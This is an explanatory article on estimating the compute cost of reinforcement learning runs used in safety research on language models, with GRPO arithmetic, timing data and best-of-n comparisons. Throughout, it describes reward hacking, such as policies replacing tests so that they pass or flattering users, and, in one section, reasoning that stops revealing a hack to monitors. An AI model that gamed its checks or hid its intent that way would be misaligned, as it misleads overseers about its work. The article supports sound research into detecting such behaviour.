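# Compute costs of reinforcement learning experiments in post-training safety research

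## What a reinforcement learning experiment on a language model involves

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a separate scorer gives it a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers apply it to language models during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into tuning on example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

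A reward only approximates what its designer wants, so a model can increase its reward without behaving as intended. Safety researchers therefore run reinforcement learning experiments, often on small models, to find out which unwanted behaviours the training produces and when. In outline, such an experiment needs a language model to start from, a set of prompts, a reward that the model can earn in unintended as well as intended ways, and enough computing power for the model to attempt the prompts repeatedly while its weights change.

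### One training step

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and each complete answer it generates during training a rollout. Training repeats one cycle, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. In the paper's standard set-up, the policy answered 48 prompts 16 times each per step, producing 768 rollouts. Each rollout could use up to 12,288 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and 2,048 for the final solution. A scorer gave every rollout a reward. The trainer converted the rewards into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse a rollout did than the other answers to the same prompt, and used them to update the model's weights. The new weights then went to the processors that generate the answers, and the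 cycle began again. The longest run took 7,400 steps.

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so it has to generate fresh rollouts each time, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reuses a fixed set of examples. Generating the rollouts usually takes more time than any other phase.

Training is on-policy when the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, generates the data from which it learns. In strictly on-policy training, the trainer waits for all the rollouts before it updates, so a single very long answer can leave most of the processors idle. Many systems therefore split the processors into "actors", which generate, and "learners", which update, and run the two at the same time. A rollout may then come from a policy several updates old. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*,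 call this gap policy lag. Khatri and colleagues let their trainers run at most eight steps ahead of the generators, which worked best among the limits they tried. According to Lambert, such systems rely on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough for stable learning, and exact synchronisation is not achievable anyway.

Compute for these runs is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so four processors running for three hours use twelve. GPU-hours on different types of processor are not directly comparable, because some processors do much more computation per hour than others. Khatri and colleagues report more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their whole study on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and cite 100,000 for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the older H800. Because the chips differ,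 the study did not use four times as much computation as the training run, even though it used about four times as many GPU-hours.

### From rewards to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the workhorse for training on checkable tasks. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, presented it as a cheaper form of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and scores each answer against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

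advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a coding task, and the scorer runs a set of tests on each, returning 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The first three attempts are wrong and score 0. The fourth is also wrong, but its code replaces the tests with an empty function, so they pass and it scores 1. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the fourth attempt and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that average, 0.433.

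| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Wrong solution | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Wrong solution | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Replaces the tests | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of which tokens earned the reward, and a clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. The calculation does not depend on how the fourth attempt passed. If one of the other three had been an honest, correct solution, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation would both have been 0.5, and the honest solution and the attempt that replaced the tests would each have received an advantage of +1.

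Some programs divide the sum of squares by the group size minus one, which in the example gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update rule, notes that the estimate depends on this convention and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

That constant matters when all four rollouts earn the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards do not change the weights. This happens whether all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, even if two of the successes are honest and the other two replace the tests. A model that already earns full reward on a prompt by cheating therefore gets no correction from that prompt.

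Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G rollouts succeed, the update is the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for one success in four, and zero for a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, which they call silent. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. By this formula, 44% of groups of eight would be silent at the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, although a silent group takes as much compute to generate as any other. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, eight rollouts recover 93% of the learning signal that a very large group would give. For one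 that it solves 5% of the time, eight rollouts recover 54%, and reaching 95% takes 69. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore take much less compute to learn from than very easy or very hard ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much a single success counts. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which, according to Lambert, gives less weight to prompts where only a few attempts succeed. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group of sixteen attempts with one success gets about 48% of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO, and about 23% without the division, other things equal. In a safety experiment that single success may be the first instance of cheating, so the choice of variant could change how quickly the model learns to cheat. Khatri and colleagues found little difference between the two variants in mathematical performance.

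The original form of GRPO also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training objective, so it can change the weights even when every response in a group earns the same reward. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out, in line with reports of large-scale training. If a model trained with a strong penalty shows no misbehaviour, the penalty may have prevented misbehaviour that the reward would otherwise have encouraged.

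### Where the reward comes from

The simplest scorer is a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and programming, where someone can write down in advance what counts as correct. Such a program checks only what its writer thought to check, as the replaced tests show.

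No such program exists for judging whether an answer is polite or helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of human preferences instead. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. People rate the answers before this last step, so the language model is optimised only against the reward model's approximation of their preferences.

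A language model can also act as judge, grading each rollout against written instructions. This avoids collecting human preferences, but every grade requires another model run, and Gholipour and colleagues list judge models among the possible causes of delay in a training step. A single reward can combine several sources, and any of them can favour the wrong behaviour. For instance, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation task whose reward partly favours sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear.

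### What safety researchers study this way

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the behaviour bypasses or damages the intended objective while the measured reward goes up. For example, in the coding environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cheats by overwriting tests. Researchers worry about more than the spoiled run, because there is evidence that a model that learns to cheat on narrow tasks can go on to misbehave more broadly.

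The side effects of RLHF are often less dramatic, such as a tendency to give longer answers. Lambert explains that the training matches the average preference of many raters, and average users often like longer, complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone rating them quickly. Deciding whether the extra length is a fault takes some judgment. As an example of handling the trade-off well, Lambert cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer under this training while it rose ten places in a public ranking based on users' votes.

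A third line of work tracks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model might write early in training that it will replace the tests, and then do so. Later it might still replace them but mention only the algorithm in its reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would no longer be warned. Training can alter this text even when the scorer checks only the final answer, because GRPO also applies the rollout's advantage to the reasoning tokens. Testing whether the altered text becomes harder to monitor requires a series of snapshots from the same run.

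### Why a finished model answers only part of the question

Testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, and it can show how often the model replaces tests or flatters a user, but not where the behaviour came from. The starting model may already have behaved that way some of the time, and the developer may have used several kinds of training in sequence. To attribute a behaviour to a reward, a researcher needs the starting model, and preferably two runs from it that differ only in whether the reward can be cheated. Substitutes that need less compute, such as DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and best-of-n sampling, which picks the top-scoring answer from an unchanged model, omit the loop in which a policy learns from its own latest attempts.

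It is also hard to predict from the starting model how often a policy will cheat. In one project EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often a policy would use an exploit while that exploit was still rare. It used a second model's reasoning to draw the exploit out, then corrected for how unlikely the policy was to produce it unaided. Early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. A model may also fail to learn to cheat even when the reward permits it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. That would fit with Qwen3-4B cheating readily when the same loophole recurs across the whole task,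 though differences between the set-ups could also explain the contrast.

Chance also plays a large part. The policy can be rewarded for a hack only after it has produced one. If it hacks once in 100,000 rollouts and each step has 768 rollouts, it has only about a 54% chance of producing a hack within 100 steps, assuming the rate stays constant until then. Even then, the hack isn't reinforced if every other rollout in its group also earned full reward.

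For this reason researchers repeat a run with different seeds, the random starting values that determine, for example, which answers the model samples. Lambert also recommends several seeds to developers, but they want the strongest model, so a lucky outlier is useful to them. A safety researcher who keeps only a run in which the model hacked, or only one in which it did not, cannot estimate how often the training produces hacking. Each additional seed uses as many GPU-hours as the first.

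## Estimating the cost of one training run

The cost of a run depends on how much text the policy generates, how long the processors take to generate it and learn from it, and what those processors cost per hour. The amount of text is a product of four numbers:

tokens = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × average rollout length

The researcher chooses the first three before the run starts. The average length depends on the policy's outputs during training, because an answer ends when the policy produces a stop marker. The researcher can only cap the length, and using the cap instead of the average gives an upper limit on the number of tokens.

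Published settings are easy to misread because "batch size" sometimes counts prompts and sometimes rollouts. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts by length, reports both for one experiment. Its rollout batch of 128 prompts, with eight rollouts each, is the same data as its update batch of 1,024 rollouts. Someone who took 1,024 for the number of prompts and multiplied by eight would overestimate the size of the run eightfold.

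For the time, Gholipour and colleagues add up the four phases of a synchronous step, in which each phase waits for the one before:

seconds per step = generation + grading + weight update + weight copying

GPU-hours = processors × steps × seconds per step ÷ 3,600

price = GPU-hours × hourly rate + charges outside the rental

Charges outside the rental include calls to a judge model that another company hosts. The other terms already include idle time, since a processor that finishes its rollouts early costs the same per hour while it waits. Dividing the number of tokens generated by the number that one fully loaded processor generates per second gives the processor-seconds the phase would take with no idle time. Subtracting this from the processor-seconds it actually took gives an estimate of the idle part. In asynchronous training the phases overlap, so their times don't add up to the length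 of a step, and it is safer to multiply the number of processors by their hours of use.

### A worked example

Wong's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* describes a project on test overwriting with Qwen3-4B. A standard run had 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step and up to 1,536 tokens per rollout, and the model's reasoning mode was off. It took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs.

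The 256 is the number of rollouts. The run sampled 16 answers per prompt, and the follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, breaks the same number down into 16 prompts with 16 answers each. If 256 were the number of prompts, the run would have produced 16 times as much text.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 200 × 16 × 16 | 51,200 |
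| Tokens, at most | 51,200 × 1,536 | 78.6 million |
| GPU-hours | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Time per step | 10,800 seconds ÷ 200 | 54 seconds |
| Implied price of one GPU-hour | $60 ÷ (5 × 3.5) | about $3.43 |
| Rental for the run | 12 × $3.43 | about $41 |

The price comes from slightly different runs in the same project, which also recorded the model's internal activations. Recording them took a fifth H200 and lengthened each run to about 3.5 hours, at a cost of about $60 per run. Because these figures are rounded, they are consistent with any price between $3 and $4 per GPU-hour.

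Wong rented the GPUs by the hour from Vast.ai and Runpod in November and December 2025. An estimate for a new run should use the current rate. Each dollar on the hourly rate adds $12 to the cost of this run, so it would cost $24 at $2 per GPU-hour and $60 at $5.

The run also gives a rough speed for checking other estimates. If every answer had reached the cap, each GPU would have handled about 1,800 tokens per second, including the time for grading and weight updates. The true speed is lower because some answers stop early. If answers averaged half the cap, it would be about 900. Cost scales more predictably with the number of steps. The coding runs in the follow-up paper last 400 steps, so at the same pace each would take about 24 GPU-hours, or $82 at the late-2025 price.

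### How much of a step goes on generating rollouts

The 54 seconds cover all four phases. How much time a faster method saves depends on how those seconds are divided among the phases. Several groups have timed the phases in their own systems.

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shares, for models with 32 billion parameters trained at a company that runs such training in production. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) report lower shares for much smaller models.

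| Measurement | Model | Answer length | Set-up | Generation as share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, maths | 32B | cap of 16,000 tokens | GRPO | 91% |
| He and colleagues, code | 32B | cap of 16,000 tokens | GRPO | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | cap of 8,000 tokens | GRPO, eight A100 processors, first 20 steps | 58–71%, mean 64% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | varies, with a few very long answers | mean of four training methods, mathematics problems | 65% |

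Answer length explains much of the spread in generation's share of the training step. The share passed 95% when He and colleagues raised the cap on answer length to 32,000 tokens or more. In Gholipour and colleagues' set-up, it rose from 49% with ordinary production-style answers to 58% with longer reasoning. Longer answers add more time to generation than to the weight update because a policy generates tokens one after another, whereas the update can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel.

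The training method also affects the share of each step spent on generation. The 65% from Chang and colleagues is an average over quite different cases. In their timings, generation took 31.8 seconds of a 42.9-second step (74%) for GRPO, but 44.1 seconds of an 81.7-second step (54%) for a variant called DAPO. The share was lower for DAPO, even though generation took longer, because the rest of the step grew from 11 seconds to 38. The DAPO runs also used a different set of mathematics problems, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

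Generation does not always take a larger share of the time in larger models. In the timings from Kim and colleagues, going from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 14-billion one multiplied generation time by about 1.5 and the time for everything else by about 1.9, so generation's share fell from 62% to 57%. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the 91%, and the long answers are a better explanation. The cap on answer length is still an imperfect guide to the share. Zhang and colleagues report up to 70% for answers capped at 16,000 tokens, well below what He and colleagues measured at the same cap. Average answer lengths can differ greatly under the same cap, and the hardware and software differed too.

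The measurement also depends on when in training it is taken. In one 32-billion-parameter run, He and colleagues saw the mean response length grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. A share measured in the first 20 steps would be too low for the rest of such a run.

Speeding up generation can shorten a training step by no more than generation's share of the step. Kim and colleagues cut generation time for Qwen2.5-7B by 24.2% by having a compressed copy of the policy draft tokens that the full policy then checked. The whole step became only 15.6% shorter because other work took more than a third of it. In a run where generation takes 91% of the time, the same cut would shorten the step by about 22%.

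### Why the slowest answers set the pace

These shares measure elapsed time, and many processors are nearly idle for much of that time. Kim and colleagues recorded when each answer finished in one step of training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Half were complete within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one finished at about 123 seconds. Waiting for the final 1% of answers therefore took about 93 seconds, or three quarters of the generation phase. For Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the answers were also complete within 30 seconds, and the last took about 88.

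To generate a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve dozens of answers, so each token takes little processor time while many answers are in progress. When only one answer is left, the processor still reads all the weights for each of its tokens. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of this late stage, the operations that depend on reading weights took around 90% of the time per token. Processors that have finished all their answers sit idle, and He and colleagues found that the earliest to finish in one step were idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

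Very long answers are rare, but a batch will almost certainly contain at least one. In a batch of 512 answers from a reasoning model with a cap of 4,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run up to the cap. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of reaching the cap, the chance that none of 256 answers does is 0.95^256, or about two in a million. Even at a 1% chance per answer, 92% of steps with 256 answers would contain at least one that reaches the cap. The cap therefore largely determines how long each step lasts, while the average length determines how many tokens the run produces.

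Lowering the cap on answer length is the cheapest remedy, but it can change the behaviour a safety researcher wants to observe. An answer cut off before it reaches a solution usually earns no reward, so a tight cap trains the policy towards shorter reasoning, whatever else the reward encourages. Other remedies change which answers the policy learns from first. Zhang and colleagues start more prompts than they need and update on the short answers as soon as these are ready, which cut the idle share from 74% to less than 6%. Some of the long answers may then mix text from several versions of the policy.

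### What raises the bill

Longer answers raise every part of the estimate except the cost of copying weights. Answer length can grow during training, so the first steps are a poor basis for estimating the average. If the mean length rose steadily from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over a run, as in the example from He and colleagues, the run would produce 5.5 times as many tokens as an estimate based on its first step.

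A bigger model takes more processor time per token, though not in strict proportion to its size. On the same eight processors and the same problems, a full step took Kim and colleagues 133 seconds with Qwen2.5-7B and 221 seconds with Qwen2.5-14B, or 1.7 times as long for twice the parameters. Llama-3.1-8B took 187 seconds, 41% longer than Qwen2.5-7B, although the two are nearly the same size. Llama's longer tail of slow answers probably accounts for part of the difference, and its run also used different problems. Past a certain size, one copy of the model no longer fits comfortably on one processor. The same group split Qwen2.5-32B across pairs of A100s, which halves the number of copies that can generate at once.

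If the number of prompts stays the same, the token count grows in proportion to group size. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts per step and compared several group sizes. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO averaged 47.3% on mathematics benchmarks after 1.56 million rollouts in groups of 64, and 47.1% after 0.63 million in groups of 16. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best result was 44.0% with groups of 128, after about 16 million rollouts, and 41.3% with groups of 16, after about 2 million. In these two comparisons, the larger groups scored 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points higher and used about 2.5 and 8 times as many rollouts, respectively.

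The same paper tests allocating rollouts selectively. The policy first makes a few attempts at many prompts, and only the prompts it solves some of the time receive the rest of their group of rollouts. Ordinary GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.9 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy, and the difference was smallest with groups of 16. In a safety experiment, this filter would postpone prompts on which the early attempts nearly all fail, and those may be the prompts on which cheating would later be the easiest way to pass. A comparison run without the loophole should at least use the same filter.

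Extra models take up memory and sometimes whole processors. Weights occupy two bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format, so a copy of Qwen3-4B needs about 8 gigabytes and a 32-billion-parameter model about 64. Training systems commonly keep one copy of the policy for generating and another for updating. A KL penalty also requires a reference model, and PPO requires a second network. Wong's runs avoided storing a separate reference model by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so switching the matrices off restores the starting model. Training all the weights takes far more memory. In 32-bit precision, the weight, its gradient and the two running averages kept by the common Adam optimiser take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 64 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

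Monitoring can cost as much as training. In Wong's project, recording activations raised a run from 12 GPU-hours to 17.5, an increase of 46%. The follow-up paper mostly used Qwen3 235B as its judge. That model's weights take about 470 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the judge would take four H200s, as many as the original training run used. If a researcher pays per call for a hosted judge instead, the cost belongs in the last term of the price formula, not in the GPU-hours. Grading by running code also uses CPU time. Wong's runs slowed down when too few CPU threads were available for the tests, and at least 32 physical cores were advisable.

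### The same run with 16,000 tokens of reasoning

Suppose the researcher switches on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, raises the token cap from 1,536 to 16,000, and changes nothing else. The simplest estimate multiplies the cost of the run by 10.4, the factor by which the cap grew.

| Quantity | Cap of 1,536 | Cap of 16,000, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at most | 78.6 million | 819 million |
| GPU-hours | 12 | 125 |
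| Time on four H200s | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| Rental at $3.43 | $41 | about $430 |

The token limit in this table is exact, but the other rows assume that answers fill the same fraction of the limit in both runs, which is often untrue. The three hours depend on the actual length of the short answers. If those averaged 400 tokens and the reasoning answers averaged 10,000, which the 32-billion-parameter run reached by its 320th step, the multiplier would be 25 instead of 10.4, and the run would take 300 GPU-hours and cost about $1,030. If the reasoning answers averaged 2,500 tokens instead, the multiplier would be 6.25 and the cost about $260. Both averages are worth measuring before anything else.

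Adding processors also stops helping sooner, because the tokens of an answer are generated one after another and a step can't finish before its longest answer does. If the 123-second answer in *EfficientRollout* ran to its cap of 8,000 tokens, it was generated at about 65 tokens per second. At that speed a 16,000-token answer takes about four minutes, and 200 steps that each contain one take more than 13 hours, however many processors are used. By the simple estimate of 125 GPU-hours, sixteen processors would finish in under 8 hours. With these long answers they would be occupied for at least 13 hours, or more than 200 GPU-hours, much of it spent waiting. Those timings come from an 8-billion-parameter model on older A100 processors. A smaller model on an H200 should generate faster, which would lower the minimum time but not remove it.

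Long answers can also exceed a processor's memory. While generating an answer, the processor stores intermediate values for each token, called the key-value cache. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers that each store 2,048 values per token, the cache takes about 147 kilobytes per token in 16-bit format. Each of the four processors handles 64 of the 256 answers, so its cache would take at most 15 gigabytes at 1,536 tokens per answer and at most 151 gigabytes at 16,000. The larger figure exceeds the total memory of an H200, even without the model. Few batches would have every answer at full length at once, but in a batch that came close, the software would have to hold some answers back until others finished, and generation would take longer than an estimate based on token count.

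Some parts of the step grow by less than a factor of 10.4. Copying new weights takes the same time regardless of answer length, and the tests run on the final code, which isn't necessarily longer when the model reasons first. Accounting for this reduces the estimate only slightly if generation already takes most of the step's time.

A short trial at the real cap can answer most of these questions. At the simple estimate of 9.4 minutes per step, five steps on four H200s use about 3 GPU-hours, costing $11. The researcher should record the average answer length, the time when the last answer finishes, the seconds spent in each phase and the peak memory use, and put those figures into the formula. A trial from the starting model measures answer lengths only at the start of the run, so a second trial from a checkpoint partway through is useful if the answers are likely to grow.

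## Deciding whether a cheaper method can replace on-policy training

A run with long reasoning costs $260 to $1,030, so comparing a reward that has a loophole with one that does not, using five seeds for each, would cost $2,600 to $10,300. A researcher should first check whether best-of-n sampling, offline preference training such as DPO, or supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacking would answer the same question. None of these methods lets a policy learn from its own latest attempts, and this limitation matters much more for some questions than for others.

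### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the researcher draws n answers to a prompt from the starting model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The weights stay the same, but the kept answers shift towards what the scorer rates highly, much as a trained policy's answers would.

The cost comes from generating and scoring the answers. Wong's run with Qwen3-4B processed about 4,270 rollouts per GPU-hour, including the weight updates. At that rate, 1,000 answers take one GPU 14 minutes and cost about $0.80. Sampling alone should be faster, because there are no updates and a processor can start a new answer as soon as it finishes the last. Very long answers then delay only the end of the job, rather than every step.

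One pool of answers also serves for many values of n. Suppose a researcher has scored N answers to a prompt and ranked them from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank N). If someone picked n of them at random, the answer at rank i would be the best of the n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's true quality by this probability and adding up the results estimates the quality of best-of-n for any n up to N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an estimator of this kind. The researcher can also rescore the same pool with a different reward, whereas on-policy training would need a new run for each one.

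### How far best-of-n moves from the starting model

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which a KL penalty limits during training. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n, it has a simple formula.

Rank all possible answers to a prompt by reward, and let u be the share of the starting model's probability that falls on answers ranked no higher than a given one. If no two answers earn the same reward and every answer is individually very unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the starting model answers. The best of n answers falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The starting model's density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n makes an answer at u likelier by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

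KL = average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

Both averages are over the kept answers, for which log u averages −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 1.84 for n = 16 answers per prompt and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 to the divergence but doubles the compute. Reaching a divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt.

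*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that for a real model the formula, which several earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. An answer with a probability of 10% covers a tenth of the range of u, and selection can't favour the top of that tenth over the bottom. The paper's example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even with a very large n, the most selection can do is make the model always give the good output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long answers usually meet that condition, but short or highly repetitive ones may not.

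Pass-or-fail rewards break the other assumption, because most answers tie. Suppose a policy solves a coding prompt honestly 20% of the time and passes by replacing the tests 0.09% of the time. Hacks then make up about 0.45% of passing answers. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it returns a hack no more often than that, even with a million samples.

In theory, training with a KL penalty has the same property. The ideal result of such training gives each answer a probability proportional to

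starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

so two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Real training does not adjust each answer separately, however. An honest solution is specific to its prompt, while the same few lines that replace the tests may pass on every prompt. Updates from many prompts can then all favour the shortcut, an effect that best-of-n cannot show because it handles each prompt on its own.

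### Looking for a rare hack

Best-of-n can find only behaviors that the starting model already produces. If the model uses a hack in 0.09% of its answers, the chance that the hack appears at least once among n answers is 1 − 0.9991ⁿ.

| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one hack | GPU time at the pace of Wong's run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 14 seconds |
| 256 | 21% | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 59% | 14 minutes |
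| 3,327 | 95% | 47 minutes |

If a model hacks in about 0.09% of its answers, 16 samples, a common group size in training, would almost always miss it. Even 1,000 samples would contain no hacks 41% of the time, so finding none in 1,000 answers is weak evidence that the model never hacks. It does rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

Best-of-n also may not return a hack that is in the pool. If the model can't solve the prompt honestly, the hack is the only passing answer, and best-of-1,000 returns it 59% of the time. But if the model solves the prompt honestly one time in five, best-of-n almost never returns the hack.

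On-policy training draws far more samples. At 256 rollouts per step, the policy has a 99% chance of producing the hack at least once within 20 steps, even if the rate does not change. At that constant rate, it would produce about 46 hacks over 200 steps, and each one can raise the rate for later steps.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) describes how ordinary samples can hide this danger. In its simplified model, good outputs have a true reward of 0, and the scorer's estimate, called the proxy reward, is also 0. Rare bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the scorer gives them a positive reward. Suppose that reward is 1 and bad outputs make up 0.09% of the starting model's answers. The scorer's mean squared error across all the starting model's answers is then only 0.0036, so it looks almost perfect. With β at 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy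 multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so 95% of the trained policy's outputs are bad.

The same group tested a remedy on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the scorer with expert labels on the starting model's outputs, but fell when the experts instead labelled a sample weighted towards outputs that optimisation could make common. Someone checking a scorer should therefore include answers from an already optimised policy, or at least answers selected by best-of-n with a large n.

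*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value statistics to forecast rare behaviours over a large number of queries from a much smaller evaluation. The method assumes that the kinds of queries do not change and forecasts the behaviour of a fixed model, so it doesn't predict how training would change the rate. The paper also warns that searching for a behaviour by optimisation can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and can also miss real ones.

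### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward

The standard comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied how much a model's true quality suffers when it optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. In most experiments, they then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO with no explicit KL penalty, and measured the gold score along the way.

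The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy model. In both curves, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The group chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, and the curve still fit.

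A researcher cannot use KL divergence to convert these curves from one method to the other. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger gain in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable way to compare scorers and see roughly how they fail, but it gives a poor estimate of when a training run would start to go wrong.

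Other results also bear on cost. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so experiments with less data mostly measure the effects of a nearly random scorer. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as the 1.2-billion one, which suggests that a small policy can replace a larger one for this question. But the group tested only two policy sizes and did not expect models this weak to manipulate their scorers strategically. It also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, but cautioned that this could depend on hyperparameters.

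Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence for their best-of-n results with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. For long free-form answers, the bound may be close to the true value.

Label quality matters as well as the amount of optimisation. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues, in which 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement among human raters, made best-of-n worse beyond n = 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the decline was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data for the proxy, and that in some cases the true reward fell from the start. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate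 it.

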